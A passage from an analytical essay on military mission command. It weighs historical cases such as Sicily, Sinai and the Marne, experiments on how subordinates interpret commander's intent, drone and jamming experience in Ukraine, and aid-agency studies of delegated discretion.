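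For B Company, this means *c* is not a fixed number. A company that has lost contact with the battalion but can still reach the next company should call it before sending anyone up the ridge, because the neighbours may know about the shelling. The Army's tests include trying to reach the commander but not the neighbours. The result depends on the neighbours being within reach, which is far from certain when the radios have failed. It also leaves out delay. In the economists' firm, headquarters decides as soon as it has heard from the managers, so no order has time to go stale. Adding a delay would presumably strengthen the case for local control.

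In practice a commander rarely knows how badly a subordinate has misunderstood the purpose of an order, and so rarely knows *b*, the cost of that misreading. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows only the largest bias an agent could have, and finds that the safest rule is to set the limits of discretion as if the agent had that bias. A commander who takes over an unfamiliar unit might likewise set limits that would contain the worst plausible misreading. Subordinates who have understood perfectly then get less freedom than they could safely use. The parallel is loose, because the paper assumes that the agent's bias always runs in one direction, while misunderstandings can run in any direction.

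*Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) models a principal who can use resources to reduce the agent's bias, much as a commander can spend an hour explaining the intent. The principal can also use resources to get better information, and the two efforts may reinforce or replace each other. In the illustration here, they reinforce each other. With orders arriving once a day in the slow battle, a clear intent saved 64 points. If better scouting also cut *e* from 4 to 2, the same intent would save 68, because the company would spend more of the day acting on its own.

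### Sicily, 1943

The Army's example of disciplined initiative is the American parachute drop on Sicily on the night of 9 July 1943. About 3,400 paratroopers were to form a buffer between the enemy and the beaches where the Seventh Army would land. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. In the manual's account, small groups attacked whatever enemy they found, cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and took a cluster of 16 pillboxes with a fraction of the planned force. The defenders assumed each attack came from a large unit, and some German estimates put the number of paratroopers at ten times the real figure.

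All four tests favoured action. The orders assumed that the men would land in the right place, so they were stale on arrival. The purpose, keeping the enemy away from the beaches, still applied wherever the men landed. The scattered groups had little coordination left to lose, and most had nobody to ask. In the model's terms, *b* and *c* were low, and the order had gone stale all at once. The case illustrates the rule well but barely tests it, because almost any sensible rule would have led them to fight.

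The story also gives initiative more credit than the evidence clearly supports. The manual takes it from a popular 2016 web article and attributes the operation's success "in large part" to the little groups, although two Allied armies were landing from the sea at the same time. The enemy overestimated the number of men in the groups because the wind had scattered them, which nobody had planned. A soldier can also cut an enemy telephone line without knowing the commander's purpose.

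The fighting at Biazza Ridge is a better example. Colonel James Gavin, who commanded the main regiment in the drop, landed many miles from his objective. He gathered what men he could, and on 11 July they held the ridge against German troops heading for the American beaches. The purpose of the mission determined where they fought, since the ridge mattered only because it stood between the Germans and the beaches.

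That same night Allied gunners shot down 23 transport aircraft bringing in more paratroopers, mistaking the planes for the enemy's. The flight could succeed only if thousands of people on ships and beaches held their fire at the right time, which the paratroopers could not have arranged on their own initiative. The Army's distinction between the phases of an air assault fits Sicily well, because the men in the air needed a timetable that the men on the ground could manage without.

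### Sinai, 1956

Israel's invasion of the Sinai peninsula in October 1956 shows the harm loose control can do. Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, said he could give a unit its orders by pointing to the Suez Canal on a map, naming the route and telling its commander to arrive within 48 hours. The commander was not to ask for more men, arms or vehicles during the fighting, because there were none to send, but was to keep reporting the unit's progress.

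The brigades moved quickly but did not always coordinate. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later blamed the emphasis on improvisation and the lack of strong control, and called the army's capacity for misadventure "limitless".

The idle brigade may not have disobeyed any order. Dayan's sample order gives a destination, a route and a deadline, but leaves out why the unit must reach the canal and what the neighbouring units are doing. A brigade with such an order has no particular reason to think it should join another unit's battle. The mistake was Dayan's choice of very loose control for brigades that sometimes needed each other. More initiative would not have fixed this unless the brigades had also known more about the common plan. The harm was evidently tolerable, since Israel took most of the peninsula in about a week, and tighter control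 might have slowed the advance.

The same campaign produced a plainer case of a subordinate going beyond an order. Ariel Sharon, who commanded a paratroop brigade near the Mitla Pass, wanted to move into the pass. The high command refused but allowed him to send a patrol. On 31 October he sent a much stronger force, which met Egyptian troops dug into the slopes. The Israelis won the fight but lost 38 men, and then withdrew from the pass.

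The American rule clearly does not excuse Sharon, because its tie-break is for subordinates who have no time to ask, and he had asked and received an answer. He thought his brigade too exposed where it was, and a commander on the spot may know something that headquarters does not, but in that case the rule has him report the danger and ask again. Dayan nevertheless took a fairly lenient view, writing that he minded a unit that failed in its task more than one that did more than it was asked. His view is close to the American regulations of 1941, and it suggests that the tie-break has a drawback the four tests do not address, since officers who know that their superiors punish hesitation more than excess have a reason to conclude that they had no time to ask.

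## Do subordinates act as their commander would have wanted?

The American rule lets subordinates depart from a stale order only to further the commander's intent, so it works only if they know what the commander would want. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) tested this with sixteen company commanders from four active US Army battalions. When events made their orders out of date, these officers did what their battalion commander wanted, for sound reasons, in about a third of cases.

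Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanised infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders. Each company commander finished with a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains to the commander how he plans to carry out the order. The company commanders thought the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

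An investigator read each battalion's orders and wrote two reports of unexpected events. In one, something had blocked the company's task, like the blown bridge in the Mill Bridge example, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's wider aims. In the other, the company had finished easily, like the early finish at Mill Bridge, and had to decide what to do next. The researchers reported that the statement of intent held enough information to guide a response in both cases.

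The battalion commander said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then thought aloud on videotape about what they would do, and the battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched his own.

Sixteen officers with two reports each gave 32 episodes. The battalion commanders saw a match in 17, or 53 per cent, but the researchers discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the information and stayed where he was, which happened to be what his superior wanted. In the other three, the two decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander had accepted the difference because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the episodes.

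This is a small sample. If the episodes were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. But they weren't independent. Each officer contributed two episodes, and the four officers in a battalion worked from the same order and answered to the same judge, so one badly written statement of intent could spoil eight episodes at once. The usual correction divides the number of episodes by

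1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of episodes in each battalion and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.2, which is only a guess, the divisor is 2.4. The 32 episodes then carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 15 and 61 per cent. The study is good evidence against the idea that company commanders nearly always do what their superior wants. It cannot tell an army where they succeed a quarter of the time from one where they succeed half the time.

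It also cannot show how much a statement of intent helps, because every company commander had one and there was no group without one for comparison.

### Why the officers went wrong

Company commanders whose decisions matched their superior's first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

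The unsuccessful officers generally did not mention the statement of intent. One decided to reposition his company when he had no time to, and the enemy would have attacked its flank as it moved. A few would not act until they had more information. Some knew what enemy units were doing but left it out of their reasoning. Others stuck to their assigned task while an event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the aims of the whole force.

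These results don't show that consulting the intent makes officers choose better. The researchers had already discounted three matches because the reasoning behind them was bad, so their definition of success partly depended on sound reasoning. Better tacticians may also be more likely to consult the intent.

A clearer statement of intent would have prevented only some of the 21 failures, because several had little to do with intent. An officer who misjudges how long it takes to move a company will go wrong however well he understands the purpose. In the earlier model, that error counts toward *e*, the loss from misjudging the situation, rather than *b*, the loss from misreading the commander. Some battalion and company commanders also disagreed about what standard terms such as "delay" meant, so an officer could understand the purpose and still misunderstand the task.

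Woods and two colleagues had found similar problems in nuclear power plants. Some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without the knowledge to do it well. Most of the failures on the tapes resemble the first problem, and the attempt to reposition the company resembles the second. In another study, of technicians working with an expert system, correct solutions departed from the prescribed procedure 78 per cent of the time. If that is typical, following the procedure to the letter is a poor default even outside combat.

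The backbriefs had also failed to reveal the misunderstandings, because a backbrief mostly covers what a subordinate will do if the plan works. B Company's commander could describe his trenches and sentries at Mill Bridge perfectly without showing that he did not know what to do if the bridge were gone. Shattuck and Woods suggest that commanders check understanding by placing their intent in hypothetical situations. Commanders could easily add a question such as "What will you do if the bridge is down when you get there?" to any backbrief.

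The study found no link between how long company commanders had served under their battalion commanders and whether their responses matched. Time served ranged from one week to 21 months. With only sixteen officers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result fits poorly with the theory of implicit intent, according to which people absorb a commander's unstated expectations through shared experience.

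A later experiment points the other way. In *Multinational Experiment 4*, which Keith Stewart describes in a review in Stouffer and Farley, headquarters staff rated how well other groups' actions fitted the commander's intent. Their ratings rose over three weeks, and were higher in a headquarters whose members worked in one place than in one whose members were dispersed. But the higher ratings may only show that people who work together become more confident that they agree, whereas the American study compared what the officers would actually do.

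### Did the officers have to find the commander's own solution?

Stewart objects that the battalion commanders seem to have judged each response against what they would have done themselves, so an officer could act well within the intent and still fail the test. For example, after the enemy blows up Mill Bridge, the battalion commander may expect B Company to measure the ford. If B Company instead seizes an undefended bridge upstream, the tanks may still cross on time, but its response does not match the one the commander expected. Stewart takes such mismatches as a sign of a problem-solving army.

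The objection changes what the results mean, as sorting the 32 episodes shows.

| What happened | Episodes | Was it within the intent? |
|---|---|---|
| The decisions matched and the reasoning was sound | 11 | Yes |
| The decisions differed, but the battalion commander accepted the response | 3 | Probably |
| The decisions matched because the officer misread the information | 3 | Yes, by luck |
| The battalion commander rejected the response | 15 | Unknown |

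The three responses along "the right lines" probably belong with the 11 clear successes if the test is whether officers understood the intent and acted within it. That makes 14, or 44 per cent. If the test is only whether the battalion commander could accept what they did, the total is 17, or 53 per cent. Stewart wonders whether some of the 15 rejected responses were also within the intent, which would raise the first figure.

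Some of the rejected decisions were probably legitimate, but perhaps not many. The battalion commanders had already accepted three decisions that differed substantially from their own, so they were not just insisting on their own solution. The failures that Shattuck and Woods describe also don't sound like inventive alternatives. Refusing to act without more information might occasionally be legitimate, but starting a move that the company has no time to finish is hard to defend under any reading of the intent. Accounting for Stewart's criticism therefore plausibly raises the estimated success rate from about a third to about a half. Even with that substantial improvement, a battalion commander who has lost contact with four companies would still expect about two of them to do something he did not want.

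Shattuck and Woods agree with Stewart about the purpose of a statement of intent, which they say should "illuminate and bound" a space of solutions within which subordinates can move freely. They found that the battalion commanders' statements often laid out a specific path instead, so an officer who met an unexpected obstacle had nothing to guide him around it. Yet their own scoring required officers to find one particular solution, rather than any solution within the commander's bounds.

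Geoffrey Hone and two colleagues proposed a fairer test, which they had not yet tried when Stewart reviewed it. A senior commander reads the orders that subordinates have written and judges whether those orders use the available forces to best serve the intent. This allows for solutions the commander would never have thought of, although a commander judging what is "best" may still prefer his own.

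### Does the wording of the intent matter?

*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) used a less strict measure: the correlation between commanders' and subordinates' rankings of possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task.

To see how this works, suppose that Mill Bridge is down and the battalion commander would rank B Company's options as follows: measure the ford, look for another bridge, clear the ridge, wait. The commonest measure of rank correlation, Spearman's, is

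1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of options and *d* is the difference between the two ranks that each option receives. A company commander who swaps the top two options scores 0.8. One who ranks all four in reverse scores −1. Under a strict test of matching decisions both would fail, since neither would begin by measuring the ford, but the correlation shows that only one of them has badly misunderstood.

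The researchers compared two kinds of intent statement. One gave the values subordinates should use to rank actions, and the other gave the specific actions the commander preferred. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced greater agreement between commanders and subordinates.

For B Company, a preferred action might be "I would rather you held the bridge than the ridge," which is useless if the bridge collapses. A statement of values might be "Getting the tanks across on time matters more to me than keeping your company together." B Company can apply this to a ford, a ferry or an option the commander never considered. The result is some of the best experimental support for the claim that a purpose stays useful longer than a task, because it compares the two directly under changed conditions. However, it concerns only whether subordinates agree with their commander,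 who may be wrong.

Clancy, Elliot and colleagues (2003), in *Command Style and Team Performance in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, avoided this difficulty by measuring how well teams did. In each team, a leader and two subordinates fought a simulated forest fire. Some leaders had to order specific actions, while others had to communicate their intentions and let the subordinates choose what to do. Teams whose leaders communicated intentions performed markedly better. They spread the mental work more evenly and made more use of what the subordinates could see.

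However, the experiment changed two things at once. Subordinates in the better teams knew what their leader intended, and they also made their own decisions. Some of the advantage may have come from relieving a leader who could not direct two firefighters quickly enough. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of teams, in which subordinates chose their own actions without knowing the leader's intentions. If those teams did just as well, the benefit would come from delegation rather than from knowing the leader's intent.

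How forcefully a commander states the goal may also matter. Hayne, Troup and Li (2013), in *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, gave teams playing a game one of two intent statements. Teams whose statement expressed the goal in authoritative language scored significantly better on measures of how they worked together. The researchers had expected such language to make the goal easier to remember and so give the team a better shared picture of the task. That is plausible, but good teamwork does not show that a team did what its commander wanted.

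### Do people know when they have misunderstood?

Other experiments have asked participants directly what their commander wants. During an Australian army experiment in 2000, P. J. Murphy gave brigade and battle group commanders one-sentence descriptions of unexpected events and asked them to rank four possible reactions by how well they fit the commander's intent. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but in one scenario three subordinate commanders largely agreed with each other and disagreed with their superior.

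This is a problem for a company that has lost contact with its battalion and calls neighbouring companies instead, because those companies may share its misreading of the intent. If three company commanders have all misunderstood in the same way, talking to each other will probably make them more certain that they are right.

Andrew Leggatt studied a much larger group in *Multinational Experiment 3*, for which more than 100 people staffed a headquarters spread over several countries. The exercise commander, an American major-general, helped to write true and false statements about his intent. Participants marked each one true or false and rated their confidence. In a separate analysis, Philip Farrell found that they were right about 70 per cent of the time. Guessing alone would give about 50 per cent, so if participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about 40 per cent of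 the answers.

Participants in the countries where English was not the main language were less accurate than the others but no less confident. Under the Army's rule, subordinates should ask when they can. Subordinates who are unsure have a reason to ask, but those who are confidently mistaken do not, so the ones who most need clarification may be the least likely to seek it.

Among the English-speaking sites, physical distance from the commander made no difference to accuracy. The groups closest to him in the organisation were more accurate, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests that rejecting them depends more on implicit intent, because commanders tend to write down what they want rather than what they do not want. If so, stating a few anti-goals would be an easy way to help people who rarely meet the commander.

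More ways to communicate did not clearly help either. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, used a similar true-or-false test in a peace enforcement exercise with mostly Singaporean soldiers. One group had text chat, email and a shared drive. The second also had video conferencing, internet calls and shared maps. The researchers expected the second group to do better, but it did worse, by a highly significant margin. However, about two-thirds of the first group had served in peace or stability operations, compared with 18 per cent of those in the second who answered the question about such service. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the extra tools did any harm, though any benefit was evidently too small to make up for the second group's lack of experience.

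### Can commanders train for it?

Shattuck turned the American study into a training exercise that a battalion can run with a video camera and a television. The executive officer, the commander's deputy, writes three to five reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded unexpectedly. The commander reasons aloud on tape about what each subordinate should do. Each subordinate does the same, and then they watch the tapes together.

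The executive officer's job is to find out why the answers differ, or whether matching answers hide different reasons. The cause might be a doctrinal term that two people define differently, or a subordinate who cannot bear to act on incomplete information. The exercise seems well suited to the failures in the original study, in which three officers reached the expected decision by misreading the information, and no one would have known without hearing their reasoning. The four battalion commanders in the study said they learned a great deal, but their company commanders were not tested again, so the study does not show that the exercise improves anything.

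Shattuck and Woods consider such training part of "imparting presence", their term for equipping subordinates to respond as the commander would if the commander could see what they see. Shattuck wants commanders to start on their first day in charge, to say what they value, and to explain both the purpose of a decision and how they reached it. If B Company hears why the battalion commander rejected the ford, for instance, it learns how he weighs a risk.

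Stewart worries that officers who learn to reason like their commander will stop looking for better solutions. Shattuck and Woods themselves quote a principle that supports this concern, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's "only variety can destroy variety". An enemy with ten possible moves has an advantage over a force that can make only one, and a battalion in which everyone thinks alike may find fewer moves than it could. But officers who reason alike can predict each other when their radios fail, which reduces the harm from lost coordination. Imparting presence is probably most valuable where companies depend heavily on one another, as at a river crossing.

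Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a simpler tool, a folding card that fits in a trouser pocket and guides a commander through a short discussion. They designed it after interviewing company leaders. The commander describes a scenario and asks a series of "what if" questions, and subordinates explain what they would do and why. The commander then tells them how closely their answers fit the intent.

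The scenarios need not be about fighting. In one example, a soldier whose unit is in Afghanistan comes back from leave and reports seeing a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar. The comrade's marriage is already in trouble, and the group must discuss whether anyone should tell him. No field manual answers that question, so the discussion shows what this particular commander cares about.

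The researchers tried the method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each leader ran team discussions of one tactical and one social scenario, which together took 45 to 75 minutes. Questionnaires before and afterwards measured how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's, and how cohesive the team felt. Both improved significantly, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. They gave the method lukewarm ratings, averaging 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5, and those who felt they had learned something about the intent liked it more.

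The study had no control group, so the improvement may have little to do with the card. The researchers had formed some of the teams at random that day and appointed one member of each as leader. People who have just met will understand each other better after talking for an hour about almost anything. A useful comparison would have half the teams spend the hour discussing something else, then give every team a surprise report like those in the American study.

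Shattuck's instructions require reports in which the commander's intent is still valid, so officers who train this way never practise for a change of purpose. The card has no such restriction, so a commander could use it to ask, "What if you heard a rumour that the garrison had surrendered?", and find out in advance how much evidence the company would want before it stopped trying to save the bridge.

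## Do organisations that delegate by intent perform better?

Even if Shattuck and Woods had found that every officer did what his commander wanted, that would not have shown that armies that delegate by intent perform better. A company commander can understand the battalion commander perfectly and still lose the battle. The battalion commander may want the wrong thing, the enemy may be stronger, or four companies may each act sensibly but fail to coordinate. An army whose captains misread half their orders may also win because it has more guns.

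Nobody can fight the same war twice under different command systems, so the evidence is less clear than an experiment would provide. Most of the military evidence comes from German history and, since 2022, from Ukraine, but the best quantitative evidence comes from aid agencies and factories.

### The German record

Admirers of mission command usually point to three victories: Prussia's over Austria in 1866, Prussia's and its German allies' over France in 1870–71, and Germany's over France in 1940. In each, the winning army expected junior commanders to act on the purpose of their orders. In a story Stewart repeats, a Prussian major excused a tactical mistake by saying that he had followed his superior's order, which he had been trained to treat as the king's. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major expecting him to know when not to obey.

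But the winners had other advantages each time. In 1866 Prussian infantry could reload their rifles lying down, while the Austrians stood up to load from the muzzle. In 1870 the French had the better rifle, but the Germans had better artillery and used their railways to bring up a larger army sooner. In 1940 German tanks had radios, and the French high command relied heavily on telephones and motorcycle messengers.

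Historians who admire the German army tend to credit delegation along with many other factors. Martin van Creveld's *Fighting Power* (1982), which compared the German and American armies of the Second World War, attributed the Germans' fighting quality to their whole way of organising an army, including how they chose officers and kept soldiers with comrades they knew. Jörg Muth's *Command Culture* (2011) stressed officer schools, which rewarded original answers in Germany and the approved answer in America. If good schools produce officers who can safely act alone and who also fight better under any system, an army that copies the delegation without the schools may gain very little. Sigg found little Auftragstaktik at the lower levels of three wartime German divisions, which makes it even harder to give delegation most of the credit.

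The choice of cases also matters. A record that runs from 1866 to 1940 begins and ends with a victory, but it includes the German defeat at the Marne in September 1914. The German chief of staff, Moltke's nephew, was in Luxembourg and in poor contact with the armies nearing Paris. He wanted the French driven away from the city, and he ordered Alexander von Kluck's First Army to follow behind its neighbour, the Second Army. Kluck judged that only his own army was close enough to drive the French away, so he pressed on ahead. When the French attacked his flank, he turned to face them and opened a wide gap between the two German armies. British and French troops advanced into it and the Germans retreated. Kluck had a fair case under most of the American tests for departing from an order, but he failed the third, which concerns the risk to everybody else.

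The Soviet victory over Germany is even harder to reconcile with the claim that delegation improves performance. Alberts and Hayes put the wartime German army at one end of their spectrum of command and the Soviet army near the other. The Soviet army had more men and tanks, but anyone who accepts that explanation should also accept rifles as an explanation for the Austrians' defeat.

Armies looking for lessons tend to collect successes. *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016) collects examples for the US Army, from a riot in Bosnia to the armoured "Thunder Run" into Baghdad in 2003. According to the foreword, they highlight the effectiveness of mission command. Such a book can explain the idea well, but it can't show how often the idea works. To find that out, researchers would have to classify a large number of armies by how they commanded, without knowing who won,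 and only then look up the results.

### Do armies practise what they preach?

An army's manuals are not a reliable guide to whether it delegates by intent. A writer whom Stewart cites thought that the British Field Service Regulations of 1935 contained doctrine that the German tank general Heinz Guderian could have been proud of, but the British army fought the Second World War in a "ponderous and positional" manner. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) studied later attempts by the American, British and Israeli armies to adopt mission command, and found that each army's existing culture hindered them.

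In a 2019 U.S. Army news article, General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said that "we preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it" from day to day. General Stephen Townsend, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, said that many soldiers found the idea confusing or insincere. Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which left junior leaders too few chances to lead. One of their remedies was a new edition of the manual, but they conceded that changing the culture would take longer.

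Opinions differ on where the gap is widest. In the foreword to Finney and Klug's anthology, Lieutenant General Robert Brown wrote that American leaders had consistently shown mission command in combat for more than a decade, but that it was less apparent in garrison and training. But the British brigadier Nigel Aylwin-Foster wrote in 2005 that in Iraq he had seen American commanders and staff at all levels reluctant to deviate from precise instructions. Both may be right, since Finney and Klug describe an army that learned to delegate while fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

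Firth's survey supports Aylwin-Foster's impression, as does Wesley Clark's remark that his own army seldom managed to command in the British way. Firth's British officers were about twice as likely as the Americans to put the higher commander's intent first, a gap that would rarely arise by chance in samples of 30. But Firth asked officers what they thought important, which may differ from how they command, as it did in the British army of 1935.

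Subordinates are partly responsible for the gap between doctrine and practice. Stewart observes that people expect and prefer detailed direction, especially when the risk is high, unless they have been carefully trained otherwise. A general with long experience of multinational command told British researchers that using mission command with people who don't understand it, or are uneasy with it, is likely to produce chaos, so coalitions generally end up with detailed orders. The gap also makes failures hard to interpret. When an army that professes mission command does badly, delegation may have failed, or hardly anyone may have delegated.

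### What drone video did to delegation

Radios and helicopters tempted commanders to run their subordinates' fights, and drones have made the temptation much stronger. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, an article by a British analyst who observed Ukrainian forces periodically over three years, describes a battalion command post that keeps six drone patrols running. Four usually watch the front line to track troops on both sides, and two do reconnaissance. Ukrainian units upload most of their video to a common system, so a general with the right password can watch a platoon attack as it happens.

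A general watching a real attack usually sees a bit of a mess. The article compares this with what instructors see on a training ground full of sensors, where even very good units make visible mistakes. Instructors discuss the mistakes afterwards and expect more next time, but a general can intervene by telephone during the attack. He probably knows more about running a company than about running a whole front, finds the familiar work comforting under pressure, and thinks he is about to watch his own soldiers die. It was not uncommon for Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, to contact and direct battalion and company commanders in sectors he considered a priority.

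When a top commander habitually directs companies himself, they start waiting for instructions. The headquarters in between lose track of what he wants, become passive, and struggle to take control again when his attention moves elsewhere. His own staff follow small fights and neglect the larger operation.

Even with constant video, a general can attend to only a few companies at a time. The simple model of an order's age leaves out this limit, so it implies that constant video should make intent almost worthless, because headquarters can replace an order before it goes stale. Suppose the general commands 60 companies and spends half an hour on each intervention. Reaching them all would take him 30 hours without sleep. While one company receives new orders every few minutes, the other 59 may hear nothing until the next day. With the earlier figures for a slow battle, a company that obeys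 the same order for 24 hours loses 576 points, while one that switches to acting on a clear intent loses 287. If the general's calls have taught all 60 companies to wait for orders, the other 59 lose more points while he helps one.

Senior commanders are sometimes right to intervene. The article gives the hypothetical example of a company that has broken through and is pushing on while enemy artillery disrupts the jammers protecting it from drones. Its battalion has little idea where the protection now ends, but a higher headquarters with a survey of the radio spectrum can see the boundary. That headquarters should warn the company, which gives it a fact it lacks and can still leave the decision to the company. Similarly, the article recommends that, as a general rule, senior commanders use the weapons and jammers under their direct control to cover their subordinates' mistakes and build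 on their successes, and resist tidying up a plan that is working well enough.

### What jamming did

Before 2022, soldiers debated whether jamming would force units to fight "unplugged". Those conditions would have been ideal for commander's intent. In Ukraine jamming is continuous, but some part of the spectrum is always available, and satellite terminals have kept networks running. A company as cut off as the one at Mill Bridge therefore seems less typical of modern war than many people expected.

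Jamming caused a different problem, because units also jam friendly forces. Near Pokrovsk in January 2025, a Ukrainian battalion's drone teams had two hours to strike a list of targets, but took eight. Their battalion had switched off its interfering jammers, but the neighbouring units had not, and nobody could easily tell which element was responsible.

According to *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, attempts by a higher headquarters to coordinate jamming swamp it with messages and paralyse the lower headquarters, because each unit keeps changing its jamming in response to the enemy. Companies that arrange matters directly with their neighbours interfere with each other far less. This fits Alonso and colleagues' result that local managers can coordinate better than headquarters even when coordination matters a great deal.

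The same direct links let companies see each other's video. In February 2024 the analyst visited a Ukrainian company command post where six people followed the battle with very little radio traffic. A Western company command post the following month had comparable equipment but was much larger and needed almost constant communication with its subordinates. The Ukrainian post was a success for local decision-making, but it is weaker evidence for commander's intent. Its staff could coordinate with the next company because they could see what it was doing, so they had less need to know what a distant commander would have wanted.

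Ukraine also provides evidence for detailed planning. An attacking company has to alternate between using its drones and jamming all drones, including its own, and a mistake in the sequence leaves its soldiers exposed. Headquarters can direct each change, units can follow standard drills, or everyone can plan and rehearse the attack beforehand. Planning and rehearsal worked best, but units had to delay when conditions changed and could not exploit a success beyond the planned objective.

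*Stormbreak*, a study by the British defence institute RUSI, describes a trade-off between speed and losses in Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Attempts at a rapid breakthrough lost equipment at an unsustainable rate. Deliberately planned attacks took Russian positions with few casualties, but gained only about 700 to 1,200 metres every five days. At that pace, an advance of ten kilometres takes six to ten weeks, and the Russians could reset their defences in the meantime. The original plan had allowed seven days to isolate the town of Tokmak, according to RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*. One shortage was of staff officers, whom battalions and brigades needed for planning. The offensive also faced minefields, which more initiative would not have cleared.

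### Fear and false reports

The war in Ukraine would be a useful test if it set Ukrainians who delegate against Russians who obey. Denys Prokopenko, the commander of Azov, a formation that grew out of a volunteer unit, describes the war in roughly those terms. In remarks reported by the news outlet NV, he says that units like his use a modern form of Auftragstaktik, in which senior command sets the goal and the desired result. The Russian army does rely on rigid drills, which make it predictable. It has also standardised its command software, but according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, this has not removed the deeper institutional limits on how well its command system fits together.

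Many Ukrainian officers describe their own army as Soviet too, which weakens the test. The Kyiv Independent's *‘Soviet’ command culture damages war effort* drew on interviews in about early 2025 with nine commanders, from company to brigade level. They described unrealistic orders from above and false reports from below, each making the other worse. An officer who reports that he has lost a position can expect an order to retake it, whether or not he has enough soldiers. So he doesn't report the loss, and his superiors go on issuing orders based on an outdated front line.

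One company commander, callsign Veter, had orders to reinforce four guardsmen in a village. The four soldiers he sent found only two, one of them unable to walk. The guardsmen's commander claimed not to have known this, although he had radio contact with them. Russian artillery later levelled the position, and all the soldiers went missing, including Veter's brother. The order Veter received was unsound from the start, so it was not strictly a stale instruction. If he had known its purpose, he would have understood why the position mattered, but he still would not have known that half its defenders had gone.

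Another former Azov officer, Bohdan Krotevych, recalled trying to report that artillery had destroyed a position. A senior officer asked him to wait a day or more, because their sector had already reported 25 lost positions and the neighbouring one only 20. Disciplined initiative depends on honest reports, and nobody can rely on getting them in an army where it is dangerous to make them.

The General Staff denied that commanders are punished just for losing ground, and said that it investigates those who conceal a loss. Some of the critics also had grievances, including Anatolii Kozel, who had lost an earlier command after criticising training and losses in an American newspaper. Krotevych said that Azov's leaders did not pass pointless orders on to their battalions, but a brigade commander may be wrong about which orders are pointless. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan told the Kyiv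 Independent that a commander should object and offer an alternative, but must do his best to obey if his superior insists, since there may be larger considerations. If the superior never explains those considerations, both men can act reasonably and still end up in open conflict.

CEPA's *Ukraine's New Generals Battle the Old System* recounts that Ukraine had begun moving towards NATO-style mission command after 2014. The Kyiv Independent reports that the older habits became dominant again after 2022, when the army grew several times over and brought many officers out of retirement. This is much the same point as Muth's about schools, since an army can recruit a hundred thousand soldiers faster than it can train officers it can safely delegate to.

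None of this shows how much command style affected the fighting. Russia's advance in Donetsk sped up sharply in the second half of 2024, when Ukraine was badly short of infantry. In *Can the Russia-Ukraine War Transition to Maneuver Warfare?*, Halem attributes the deadlock partly to weaknesses in command, training and manpower on both sides, and partly to technology that finds and strikes anything that moves.

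### Aid projects in unpredictable countries

Two large civilian studies compare organisations more systematically. They measured discretion, meaning how much the people on the spot may decide for themselves, but did not record whether anyone had told those people the purpose of their work. The studies therefore test only half of mission command.

Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, studied more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. The agencies or outside evaluators had rated each project for success, which Honig put on a six-point scale. He gave every agency an autonomy score, *A*, between 0 and 1, and measured how unpredictable a country was, *U*, with an index of state fragility. In simplified form, his model is

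rating = *β*₁*U* + *β*₂(*U* × *A*) + controls.

The first coefficient was negative, meaning that projects did worse in less predictable countries. The second was positive, meaning that ratings fell less steeply for agencies with more autonomy. Between a country as stable as Armenia and one as fragile as Nigeria, ratings fell by more than half a point for the least autonomous agency and by about 0.06 of a point for the most autonomous.

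Honig compared each agency's projects only with its other projects, because a rating of four from one agency may be equivalent to a three from another. An agency that overrates all its projects equally therefore doesn't bias the result, but the study can't show which agency did better in a given country. Honig thinks tight control may well be superior in predictable places, but his data don't show how unpredictable a country has to be before discretion is the better choice.

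The result held when Honig accounted for who had evaluated each project, and autonomous agencies did not seem to be choosing easier countries or sectors. A bigger worry is that the nine thousand projects share only nine autonomy scores, one per agency, so one or two unusual agencies could affect the result a good deal. The score also combines an agency's willingness to give up control with its political security, and it draws on measures such as how predictable the agency's aid is. Predictable aid might help a project through a crisis no matter who makes the decisions.

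Two projects to improve the running of municipalities in South Africa show how discretion might have helped. The American agency USAID, which ranked 30th of 33 agencies for autonomy, began with training sessions and counted who attended, which one person involved called counting "bums on seats". Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), which ranked second, placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported against. Honig judged DFID's project substantially more successful, though not a triumph. But resident advisers may be more useful than training sessions even when they work to strict targets.

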